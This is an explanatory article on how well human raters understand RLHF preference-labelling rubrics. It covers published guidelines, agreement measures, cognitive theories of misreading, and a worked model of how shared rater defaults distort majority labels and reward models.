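# How well human raters understand complex preference-labelling rubrics and instructions

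## What preference raters are asked to do

Preference labelling means comparing two or more outputs of an AI system and recording which one is better. Companies that build chatbots pay people to do this, then use the recorded choices to train their models towards the kind of answer people favour. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call these people annotators, labellers or crowdworkers; "rater" covers all of them.

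Raters work from guidelines, a written document that explains the task. Most guidelines contain a rubric, which explains what makes an answer good and how to score or rank answers. Some guidelines fit on a screen or two, while one public example is 182 pages long. The people who write guidelines rely on raters' comprehension, which here means the ability to apply the guidelines as intended, including to cases they don't mention. Comprehension is hard to observe because a company sees only the labels, and labels from a rater who misunderstood the instructions look like anyone else's.

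### From a prompt to a reward model

A preference label starts with a prompt, the question or request that a user gives the model. The model writes two or more answers. A rater reads them with the guidelines at hand and picks the best one, sometimes also marking how much better it is. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes each item in such a dataset as one prompt, two responses and a crowdworker's choice between them. When several raters judge the same pair, the company combines their choices, for instance by majority vote.

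Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a second AI system that learns to predict which answer raters would favour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. The ranking data covered about 33,000 prompts.

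For each answer to a prompt the reward model produces a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred answer in each pair gets the higher number. If r(w) is the reward of the answer the rater chose and r(l) the reward of the one the rater passed over, the loss that training tries to reduce is, for one pair,

−log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference between the two rewards represents the log odds that a rater would prefer the first answer to the second. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means about 73%, and 2 means about 88%. When the rewards contradict a rater's label, the loss is large and training moves the rewards towards agreement with the label. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to write answers that get a high reward, with a penalty for changing too far from the original model.

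This arithmetic doesn't include the rater's reasons for choosing an answer. If one rater picks an answer for its accuracy and another picks it for its length, the reward model receives the same data point twice. The harm from choosing answers for reasons like length depends on how common such choices are and whether raters' mistakes lean the same way. Some of the information raters do record is also lost. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's counterpart to the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers mark the strength of each preference. They then dropped the comparisons with the weakest marks and counted the rest equally.

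### What the published guidelines ask for

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives OpenAI's InstructGPT guidelines as the popular example of instructions for raters. OpenAI asked its raters to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and it defined each term and listed examples. Helpfulness included answering the question users meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and not assuming that "football" means the American game. Truthfulness included correcting a false premise in the question.

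The harder part was weighing the three qualities when they conflicted. In most tasks, raters were to rank a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. They could reverse that order only if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes domain such as medical advice or loan applications. If two answers were about equally helpful but faulty in different ways, raters had to decide which was more likely to harm the end user, or mark a tie if the task did not make that clear. As a guide to borderline cases, OpenAI asked raters which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Raters had to judge what counted as "much", "slightly" and "high-stakes", and OpenAI attached no number to any of them.

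These rules applied to the final evaluation of the models. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the opposite priority for the training data, with helpfulness to the user first. A contractor who worked on both had to switch from one order to its opposite. The data vendor Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* tell raters to rank by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness "in that order", which agrees with OpenAI's training rule and contradicts its evaluation rule. Raters who move between projects can therefore be given nearly the same three criteria in a different order of priority.

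Anthropic took a different approach in 2022, when Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" mostly "as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make this as good a use of effort as collecting a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They chose their regular workers by the quality of their writing, without testing agreement. They still gave raters plenty of instruction through a pop-up explaining the basic task, a separate page of longer advice with examples, and Slack discussions of difficult cases with regular workers. The separate page included instructions to fact-check specific claims, treat every web link with suspicion, and never reward the model for pretending that it could look something up or ask a colleague. When both answers were equally good or bad, raters were supposed to press a button near the middle of the scale,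 which indicated a weak preference, and the researchers discarded data from this region.

Anthropic also ran a harmlessness task, in which workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then chose the *more* harmful answer. The interface was nearly the same as in the helpfulness task, where workers chose the more helpful answer.

The advice about links did not work well. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred answers with links that led nowhere, though they add that they had not expected much fact-checking. We cannot tell from the labels whether those workers missed the warning, forgot it or decided that checking was not worth their time. Most of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, who were paid by the task, not by the hour.

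*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a project to simulate human feedback cheaply, paid raters $0.50 for the two minutes needed to read its guideline. The guideline asks raters to consider whether a response is helpful, whether its language is natural, whether it is accurate, and which response appeals to their own aesthetics. The list ends with "And so on", and raters are then told to decide by their own judgment and preference. They could mark either response as "better" or "slightly better", but were asked to use the "slightly" options as little as possible. The guideline contains three worked examples, although its text mentions only two. In one, the task is to replace the first verb of "I love surfing" with a synonym, and the guideline treats "I hate surfing" as the closer attempt because it at least changes the verb.

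*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), partly derived from OpenAI's document, is even shorter. Raters use a scale from 1 to 8 to judge which answer is more helpful, meaning the one they personally find more useful, and are given a short list of faults to look out for.

Google's guidelines for search quality raters, the people who judge its search results, are at the other extreme. The edition of 11 September 2025 has 182 pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). Grounding Page's *Google Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026), from a less authoritative reference site, still listed that edition as the latest in February 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025) reports that the document had 170 pages until January 2025, when Google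 added 11, including new material on how to rate pages that serve only a minor interpretation of a query. Google also trims the guidelines, and its *Search quality rater guidelines update* (2023) announced the removal of outdated examples and simpler definitions for the "Needs Met" scale, which measures how well a result serves the person searching.

Like preference labelling, search rating can involve comparing two outputs. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes side-by-side tests, in which a rater sees results from the current search engine next to results from a trial version. But Google uses the ratings to measure changes to the search engine, and they do not directly affect how a page ranks. Google's document gives a fair idea of how long a rubric for paid raters can get, though it is not evidence of what AI companies give theirs.

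### Whose judgment the guidelines want

These documents differ in whose opinion a label should express, as well as in length. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and classes Anthropic's 2022 work as evidence.

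What counts as a mistake depends on the rater's role. A rater who extends the designers' judgment is wrong whenever the designers, on reflection, would have chosen the other answer, but a rater with authority cannot be wrong in that way. Coyne argues that many instructions leave the role unclear. Raters told to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, their own sense of those words or the standards of the community. He conjectures that this may partly explain why raters agree so little. OpenAI's definitions narrowed the words considerably but did not settle whose view of harm to use, and the customer-assistant question still leaves raters to rely on their own taste.

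In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues told raters to follow their own preferences, but selected the 16 raters whose choices in a qualification test best matched the authors'.

### What is not public

Most of the preference guidelines above date from 2022 and 2023, and outsiders cannot tell how closely current practice resembles them. Lambert writes that the buyer and the vendor of preference data agree on intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and that collecting this data is among the most opaque parts of RLHF. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. The balance between human labels and labels from other AI systems in the latest models is also unknown.

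A published document would show the instructions at only one moment. OpenAI amended its InstructGPT instructions during the project when they proved confusing or inconsistent. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* recommends a process for collecting edge cases from raters and updating the text. It also describes the "clarification tracker", a spreadsheet of questions and rulings that many projects keep, and warns against leaving rulings in a Slack channel, where newcomers struggle to catch up. A rater's instructions can therefore be spread across a document, a spreadsheet and recent answers to questions. Even Google's openness has limits. Cyrus Shepard, who writes about search, says that strict non-disclosure agreements keep him from reproducing the forms Google provides for the job.

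### Three sources of disagreement

Two raters can label the same pair differently for reasons that need different fixes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes operational failure (a rater misreads the task), policy ambiguity (the instruction is ambiguous) and value pluralism (the raters disagree about values).

Raters misread a task when they are wrong about what to judge or how to judge it, on a point that the instructions settle. Suppose the guidelines define a scale from 1 (answer A is much better) to 7 (answer B is much better). A rater likes A but enters 7, because 7 was the top mark for any answer on a previous project. That 7 is a mistake about the scale, not evidence about human values. Training, a test question before the work begins or a better label on the slider would all help.

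An ambiguous instruction is one that reasonable readers can apply in different ways. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer the more concise answer, and a user has asked how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One answer has three sentences, one of them padding. The other has ten short steps and no padding. Raters who take "concise" to mean short will pick the first, while those who take it to mean free of padding will pick the second. More training cannot fix this until the guidelines' author decides which meaning is right. The author can then rewrite the rule or add an example.

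In a value disagreement, raters understand the instructions the same way but still choose different labels. Suppose two raters must choose the better advice for a woman who asks whether to tell her dying father that his business has failed. One answer urges her to tell him, and the other urges her to let him die in peace. A clearer rubric could make the raters choose the same label, but only because someone at the company had decided which answer was better. Someone has to decide whose views should count, and perhaps whether to keep the disagreement in the data instead of averaging the labels.

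Majority voting keeps only the most common label in all three cases. This discards the label of the rater who misread the scale, but it also hides the two meanings of "concise" and discards the less common view about the dying father.

The categories are easier to define than to apply. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. They fitted a small set of readable rules to each rater's labels and compared those rules with ones derived from experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user was offensive, which the researchers class as a misreading because the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others had marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The researchers attribute this to the policy, which left unclear whether changing the subject was good enough. But these raters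 may have understood the policy and held a stricter view of harm, which would produce the same labels. The researchers concede that the boundary between an unclear policy and a difference in values is often blurry, because clarifying an ambiguous policy often means making a choice about values.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Companies usually cannot ask why each label came out as it did, so they measure how often raters give the same one. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters match. It flatters them, since two people who choose without reading will also match quite often. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for two raters, takes the chance matches out:

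κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Rater 2 picks the first answer | Rater 2 picks the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks the first answer | 60 | 10 |
| Rater 1 picks the second answer | 10 | 20 |

Two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and each picks the first answer 70% of the time. If they chose independently at those rates, both would pick the first answer in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the pairs and the second in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. With the same 80 matches, kappa would be 0.60 if each rater picked the first answer half the time, and slightly below zero if each picked it 90% of the time.

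Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from independent guessing, but not for agreement that comes from a shared misunderstanding. Two raters who understand none of the rubric might both always choose the longer answer. If the longer answer comes first in half the pairs, chance agreement is 0.5, observed agreement is 1, and kappa is 1, its maximum. Whole teams can agree in this way when they share a default criterion that they use when the instructions are unclear or forgotten.

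Low agreement is also weak evidence that raters misunderstood their instructions. Raters who follow Lambert's instruction to choose whatever they personally find more useful should disagree when their needs differ. Coyne makes the general point that agreement is a suitable measure when raters apply a single standard, but not when they represent a varied population. Difficult topics can also lower agreement. Anthropic's workers reviewed one another's choices, and Bai and colleagues found that those who brought up harder topics often got lower agreement scores because the two answers were harder to tell apart. In the InstructGPT project, contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% for an unscreened group, but this is little reason to think that screening reduced understanding.

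Comparing raters' labels with those of the people who wrote the guidelines comes closer to testing comprehension, provided the comparison includes cases where the raters' understanding is in doubt. For the AlpacaFarm qualification round, Dubois and colleagues kept 25 pairs on which most of the five authors who had labelled them agreed. This excluded the pairs that divided the authors, where a rater would have needed the guidelines most.

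## Theories of how readers understand instructions and what they do when they fail to

Psychologists have several theories of how people get from a written text to an answer, and what they do when they do not understand it. These theories come from studies of survey respondents, students and readers of short passages. Most of the survey studies ask people for their own opinions, whereas a rater often has to apply someone else's standard. The theories still make definite predictions about labelling, and one invented example is enough to compare them.

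Nadia is a rater with 40 pages of guidelines. Her rubric has six criteria, which she scores from 1 to 5 before recording an overall preference. Page 3 contains a priority rule: a major accuracy error outweighs everything except safety. Page 31 defines a major error as one that the user is likely to repeat as fact. The prompt on her screen comes from a parent who wants leap years explained to a nine-year-old in under 80 words. Answer A is 70 words long, correct and rather dry. Answer B is 160 words long and friendly, with a story about a girl born on 29 February, and it claims that every fourth year is a leap year without exception. That is false, since 1900 was not a leap year. The rubric's author would give these scores:

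| Criterion | What it covers | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the request | Does what the user asked, within any limits the user set | 5 | 2 |
| Accuracy | Makes only true claims | 5 | 2 |
| Safety | Puts nobody at risk | 5 | 5 |
| Completeness | Covers what this user needs | 4 | 5 |
| Concision | Leaves out what this user doesn't need | 5 | 2 |
| Tone | Is friendly without flattery | 3 | 5 |

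A wins by 27 points to 21, and it also wins under the priority rule. Nadia chooses B.

### Four stages of a judgment

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering a survey question into four stages. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, use them to form a judgment, and choose a response. A rater who misapplies a rubric could have gone wrong at any of these stages.

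At the first stage, a rater works out what each criterion means, and what she has just read can affect her interpretation. In one experiment, Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. Support was 12.5% after neutral questions and 27.5% immediately after a block of questions about inflation, apparently because respondents took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. Scattering the same inflation questions through the questionnaire produced no such rise. In a replication with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question itself made the issue clear. Suppose Nadia has spent the morning on medical questions, where a complete answer lists every warning. She may apply that meaning of "completeness" to the leap-year question and reward B for covering more. A clear definition of the criterion should prevent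 this if she remembers it.

The second stage is remembering. Nobody keeps 40 pages in mind, so Nadia works from the parts she remembers. Tourangeau and Rasinski compare retrieval to sampling that over-represents the most accessible ideas. Ideas are more accessible when someone has used them recently or often, whether or not they are important. Nadia scores tone on every task, but she may not have needed the definition on page 31 for a week. People also tend to remember the gist of a text rather than its wording. "Accuracy comes first, mostly" is a fair gist of the priority rule, but it omits the part that decides this case.

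At the third stage Nadia combines what she has retrieved. Tourangeau and Rasinski draw here on the psychologist Norman Anderson, who proposed that people place each consideration on a scale, give it a weight and combine the results, for instance by averaging:

overall judgment = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆),

where s is the score on a criterion and w its weight. With equal weights, the author's scores average 4.5 for A and 3.5 for B. If completeness and tone count three times as much as the other criteria, the answers tie at 4.1. If they count four times as much, B wins by 4.25 to 4.0. Nadia could therefore agree with the author on all twelve scores and still choose B, simply because a warm tone and a good story are the most noticeable things on the screen. The priority rule is not an average at all, since no amount of charm can make up for a major error. A rater who is used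 to weighing things up may break it without noticing.

Finally, Nadia has to turn her judgment into a mark on the company's scale. She may mix up the ends of the scale, or change her answer before giving it. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe respondents who adjust their answers to fit earlier ones or to make a good impression. A rater who knows that her employer compares her labels with her colleagues' has a reason to enter the label she thinks they would choose.

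The four stages are more useful for sorting errors than for describing how people think when they answer, and researchers have little direct evidence that people go through them in order. In a later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) accepts that this approach neglected motivation and the social side of answering questions.

### Knowing the words without understanding the rule

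A rater may remember an instruction perfectly and still misapply it. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson distinguish two results of reading. The textbase is the meaning the text expresses. The situation model is the reader's mental model of what the text describes, built by combining the text with prior knowledge and the purpose of reading. Their example is a passage about the valves of the heart. A reader who doesn't connect it with the layout of the heart's chambers may be able to recite the passage and say that it is about valves, but can't correctly work out how the heart functions.

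For a rubric, the situation model includes the people who will use the answers and the reasons for the rules. If Nadia has only the textbase, she can quote the definition of a major error but still picture something dangerous or glaring, so a slip about the year 1900 looks too small to count. If she imagines the child repeating the claim at school, the definition obviously applies. Raters need the situation model for cases that the guidelines don't mention. A quiz that asks raters to repeat definitions would test only the textbase.

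Readers usually build this model without deliberate thought. In the process Kintsch set out in *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (1988) and later summarised (Kintsch, 2005), readers make many inferences at once, relevant or not, and then quickly drop those that don't fit with the rest. Kintsch and Rawson liken ordinary reading to perception. Anyone who reads that a turtle sat on a log while a fish swam under it knows immediately that the turtle was above the fish. Skilled readers reason a text out only when this process breaks down. This ease is a problem when guidelines use everyday words in special senses, because Nadia already has a meaning for "major" and it will come to mind before she has any reason to stop and think.

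A reader's understanding of a text can also be hard to change once formed. Richter and Singer (2017) review evidence that readers often fail to revise it even when they should. A rater may therefore read a correction to the guidelines and keep applying the original version.

### The load on working memory

People use working memory to briefly hold and process information while they think about it. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, attributes many failures of instruction to working memory's small capacity. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, stress that this limit applies to new information and effectively disappears for material that people have already learned and organised in long-term memory. For example, a fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one item,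 while someone learning to read English has to assemble it from many separate marks.

Cognitive load depends on how many elements a person has to consider together. Nadia's six criteria would be fairly easy to apply if she could score them one at a time and forget each before starting the next. But the user's 80-word limit affects what counts as complete, concision conflicts with completeness, and the priority rule makes accuracy relevant to every other criterion. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and each pair that interacts gives her one more thing to keep in mind while she reads two answers.

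Sweller and colleagues distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material for a particular learner, from extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. The conflict between concision and completeness is intrinsic, so an author can reduce it only by simplifying the task or waiting until Nadia has more experience. The 28 pages between the priority rule and its definition add extraneous load, which the author could quickly remove. Page count is a poor guide to difficulty because forty familiar pages may be easier for Nadia than two new ones whose rules all depend on one another.

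The theory also explains why worked examples help novices. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), Sweller argued that people who solve a problem by repeatedly comparing where they are with where they want to be use up much of their mental capacity, leaving little for learning the general pattern behind the problem. A worked example supplies the whole solution, so the learner can concentrate on the steps and when they apply. Sweller and a colleague first reported the benefit in algebra in 1985. A good example for Nadia would include a charming answer with a small but repeatable error, its score, and an explanation of why the priority rule decides the outcome. If the example showed only which answer won, she would have to work out the reasoning herself.

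Sweller and colleagues call the evidence for worked examples very strong, but add that the examples help experts less and are hard to design well. The wider theory also has a weakness, because many of the experiments did not directly compare cognitive load. Researchers used the theory to design a teaching method and, if students learned more, counted that as support for the theory. The experiments also concern learning, whereas Nadia is allowed to keep her guidelines open. She can look things up instead of remembering them, though this takes time and she first has to realise that she needs to.

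### The illusion of knowing

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, tested whether readers notice when they have failed to understand. They told 94 psychology students to read three short texts each and look for contradictions. Two of the three texts ended with adjacent sentences that contradicted each other. One passage reported erratic changes in American political opinion and then explained why opinion was so stable. Students also rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers recorded an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4.

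When the text was a single paragraph, illusions occurred in 6% of cases if the last sentence referred back to the disputed point ("this stability"), and in 15% if it presented the conflicting claim as new information. Adding two introductory paragraphs raised these figures to 23% and 51%, although the final paragraph was the same. The researchers suggest that readers compare a phrase that refers back with what they have already read, but connect new information to their understanding of the text without checking it. A longer text gives them more points to connect it to.

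Glenberg and colleagues suggest that this misplaced confidence arises because readers assume they understand until they notice a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. A familiar word like "major" doesn't alert them to a problem. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) likewise treats the feeling of comprehension as a fallible inference that people make about themselves, rather than a direct reading of what they know.

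Raters may read more deeply than these students did, because they have to use their guidelines. The students expected a true-false test, and Glenberg and colleagues think that readers preparing for an essay might have aimed for a deeper understanding, in which case the introductory paragraphs could even have helped. But the students missed contradictions in neighbouring sentences even though they had been told to look for them. Nadia hasn't been told to look for contradictions, and she has 40 pages to read.

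Knowing a subject does not reliably keep readers from misjudging how well they understood a text about it. *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension* (Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues, 1987) reports three experiments that found signs that readers judge their familiarity with the subject rather than what they learned from the text. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein tested students of physics and music theory and found that the more expert students were in a subject, the less well their confidence predicted their scores on texts about it. If this applies to guidelines, a former teacher might be especially sure she knows what a complete explanation for a child looks like, and especially unlikely to check the company's definition.

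Asking raters to raise questions when they are unsure doesn't help those who misunderstand an instruction but feel sure of it. The clarification tracker that Mercor describes will miss ambiguities that raters resolved without noticing. Testing raters seems more promising, since the 1987 experiments also found that a pretest with feedback made readers better at judging their own understanding.

### What raters judge by instead

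A rater who doesn't understand a criterion still has to enter a label. The theories differ on what she uses instead of the criterion and whether she knows she is doing so.

In 1991 the political psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys. If the best answer would take a lot of mental effort, some respondents settle for one that is good enough. They may carry out the retrieval and judgment stages carelessly or skip them. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* explains that the likelihood of satisficing depends on the difficulty of the question and the respondent's ability and motivation. These factors may affect one another, but *Presidential Address. Far From Ordinary Questions*, a 2020 lecture to survey researchers, points out that the effect of difficult questions on motivation has received little attention.

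For Nadia, mild satisficing would mean comparing the answers only on the two or three qualities that are easiest to see. In a more extreme case, she would give every criterion a 4 or choose the first answer that looked acceptable. The theory predicts more satisficing late in a shift, on long answers, and where a company pays by the task. It also predicts that the order of the options will matter. People who read the options tend to favour the first, while people who hear them tend to favour the last, which is freshest in their minds. Labels produced by satisficing may not look careless. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* starts from the prediction that satisficing makes a person's answers look more consistent with one another than they should, as Nadia's would if she gave every criterion a 4.

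Unlike satisficing, which involves too little effort, question substitution can happen to someone who is trying. Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, first published in 2002, propose that people often answer an easier question in place of a difficult one. Nadia has to decide whether B is accurate, which would mean checking the calendar rules. Instead, she answers the much easier question of whether B sounds as if its writer knows the subject. That answer comes to mind immediately, and she enters it under "accuracy" in good faith. Kahneman (2018), in the published text of his Nobel lecture, cites the suggestion that people's monitoring of their own intuitive judgments is normally quite lax. Substitution does little damage when both questions have the same answer, so it should produce errors mainly on responses that are fluent and confident but wrong.

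The closely related halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression of a person to affect ratings of their separate qualities. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, named it in 1920. If Nadia likes B, she may give it 5 for accuracy and 4 for concision, although it is wrong and twice the permitted length, and take a few points off A because it bored her. She could easily give B 28 points and A 23, even though the form was designed to make her consider each quality separately. Scores that rise and fall together don't prove a halo effect, because a good writer may be accurate, concise and friendly all at once. A pair like this one is a better test, because it includes a response that is strong on some qualities and weak on others.

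Some labels may have no consistent basis. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who were asked the same political questions at different times often gave answers that had little to do with their earlier ones. He concluded that many had no real opinion and had answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these "non-attitudes" to preference labels. A rater comparing two nearly identical greetings has no grounds for preferring either but must still choose one. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. Constructed preferences contain some information about what the person values, though they may change with the wording or the order of the answers.

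Ghafouri and colleagues concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one concrete answer is clearly better, and expect more trouble with unfamiliar or value-laden questions. Converse's finding also has to be adapted for Nadia, because her job is to apply a rubric. For her, a non-attitude would mean having no idea which answer the rubric favours. Asking her to label the pair again next week might reveal this, but it would not reveal a steady misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each could apply their own reading consistently.

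The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume by default that speakers are cooperating, by being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary but no more so, and use these assumptions to work out what a speaker meant. Schaeffer and Presser (2003) note that people bring conversational norms into survey interviews. There is no obvious reason why they would abandon them when reading guidelines. Nadia sees six criteria with six identical scales and infers that they count equally, since otherwise the author would have designed the form differently. If tone has five pages and accuracy has two, she infers that tone matters more. These inferences would be sensible if the author had planned the guidelines carefully, but long guidelines often grow as people add to them, and five pages on tone may only mean that many raters asked about it. Conscientious raters probably make more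 of these inferences than careless ones, because they try harder to work out what the author wanted.

### Where the predictions conflict

Nadia chooses B on nearly all of these accounts, so her label cannot show which is right. The accounts do differ on what would have changed her choice:

| Why Nadia chose B | What should lead her to choose A |
|---|---|
| She could not keep the priority rule and its definition in mind together | Printing both next to the accuracy score |
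| She imagined the wrong kind of "major" error | A worked example with a harmless but repeatable error |
| She did just enough to finish | More time, better pay or a shorter task |
| She judged how knowledgeable B sounded | Having to check one factual claim before scoring |
| Her liking for B spread to every score | Giving accuracy to a separate rater who sees only the factual claims |
| She assumed that all six criteria count equally | A statement on the form that they don't |
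| She had no view and picked one | Nothing reliable, since her choice may change anyway |

The theories disagree most about whether more detailed instructions help. If raters misjudge because wording is vague, a longer definition should help. Tourangeau and Rasinski's replication supports this, since clear wording removed the effect of the preceding questions. Grice's account also implies that a rater with fewer gaps to fill will make fewer wrong guesses. But cognitive load theory predicts that additional rules will hurt if they give her more to consider at once, and the experiment on contradictions suggests that extra text can make failures of understanding harder to notice. Both sides can be right, because some details save effort and others add work. Stating that a false general rule is a major error saves Nadia from having to decide that herself, while ten exceptions to the 80-word limit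 give her ten more things to check. On this view, raters who already know the basic rules should benefit more from added exceptions than newcomers do.

Sweller's cognitive load theory favours worked examples for novices, but a novice who reads as Grice describes will assume that everything in an example is there for a reason. If the winning answer is longer in every example, she may conclude that the company prefers long answers. Together, the two theories support including examples but varying their irrelevant features.

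Paying raters to take care should reduce satisficing but not an illusion of knowing, because Nadia has no reason to spend extra effort on a rule she thinks she understands. Extra motivation could even make her apply the wrong rule more consistently. Practice reduces the load of the familiar rules, but it also makes them come to mind more easily than the rare ones and makes the whole document feel familiar. A veteran might therefore be faster and more accurate than a newcomer on ordinary pairs but worse on the unusual pair that page 31 was written for. Researchers have tested several of these predictions on jurors, survey respondents and examiners, and a few on raters.

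## A simple model of how misunderstood instructions change labels

Some companies have several raters label the same pair, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. Nadia's choice in the leap-year example would then be one vote among several. Whether the vote corrects her mistake depends on what the other raters base their choices on when they fail to apply the rubric. The arithmetic below illustrates this with invented numbers.

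Suppose the rubric favours answer A. Each rater applies the rubric with probability c and then chooses A. Otherwise the rater uses a default, such as length or tone, which leads to A with probability d. The chance that a rater chooses A is

P(A) = c + (1 − c)d.

Raters judge independently, and the company keeps the majority's choice. In the examples, c is 0.4, so raters apply the rubric to fewer than half of the pairs.

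### Random guesses and shared defaults

If raters who don't apply the rubric guess at random, d is 1/2 and P(A) = 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.70. A majority of five picks A if exactly three, four or five raters do, and the probabilities of those outcomes are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. The majority vote therefore picks A about 84% of the time, which makes it more reliable than a single rater, who picks A 70% of the time.

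Now suppose every rater's default is the longer, friendlier answer, which here is B. Then d is 0 and P(A) is 0.40. A majority of five picks A about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater.

| Raters per pair | Majority picks A (random guessing) | Majority picks A (shared default for B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% |

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. Adding voters makes a majority more reliable if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less often than that. If raters guess at random when they don't apply the rubric, P(A) is (1 + c)/2, which is above one half whenever c is above zero. The majority will then get the right answer if there are enough raters, even if they rarely apply the rubric. If they share a default for B instead, P(A) equals c, so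 the threshold is c = 1/2. A weaker default lowers the threshold, for example to 0.375 if the default leads to B only 80% of the time.

The labels alone also can't show whether more than half of them are reversed. Raters who prefer A but reverse 60% of their labels produce the same data as raters who prefer B and reverse 40%. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) describes a method for estimating the share of reversed preference labels in a dataset, but it works only if the true share is below 1/2. Labels that are reversed more than half the time still contain information for someone who knows which ones they are. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels made it better.

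### How misreading stays hidden

Longer answers are often more complete, and friendly ones often suit the user, so raters' reliance on a shared default is harder to notice than if the default were usually wrong. Suppose the default and the rubric favour the same answer on 80% of pairs. Raters with c = 0.4 get all of those right, plus 40% of the remaining 20%. Their total is 88%, which would probably satisfy a manager who checked a random sample of their work.

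Compare them with raters who understand the rubric fully but make a random slip on 12% of pairs. Both groups are 88% accurate, but they differ in other ways:

| | Shared default, c = 0.4 | Random slips on 12% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 88% | 88% |
| Two raters give the same label | 90% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 86% | 99% |

The group that misunderstands the rubric agrees more often but produces worse final labels. If its members never applied the rubric, they would agree on every pair and still be right on 80% of them.

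Having raters label the same items again doesn't reveal a consistent misreading either. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes a grid that combines agreement between raters with each rater's agreement with their own earlier labels, and treats high scores on both as a sign of good quality or a straightforward task. Raters who always used the same default would also score high on both. To detect them, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups respond to an item differently.

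### From labels to rewards

The rule that the difference between two rewards equals the log odds of a preference comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. As Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write it:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A))).

For P(A) = 0.70 this is ln(0.70/0.30), or about +0.85. For P(A) = 0.40 it is ln(0.40/0.60), or about −0.41. Random guessing therefore shrinks A's advantage, while a shared default gives the advantage to B. (If every rater applied the rubric, the formula would call for an infinite difference, which no real reward model reaches.)

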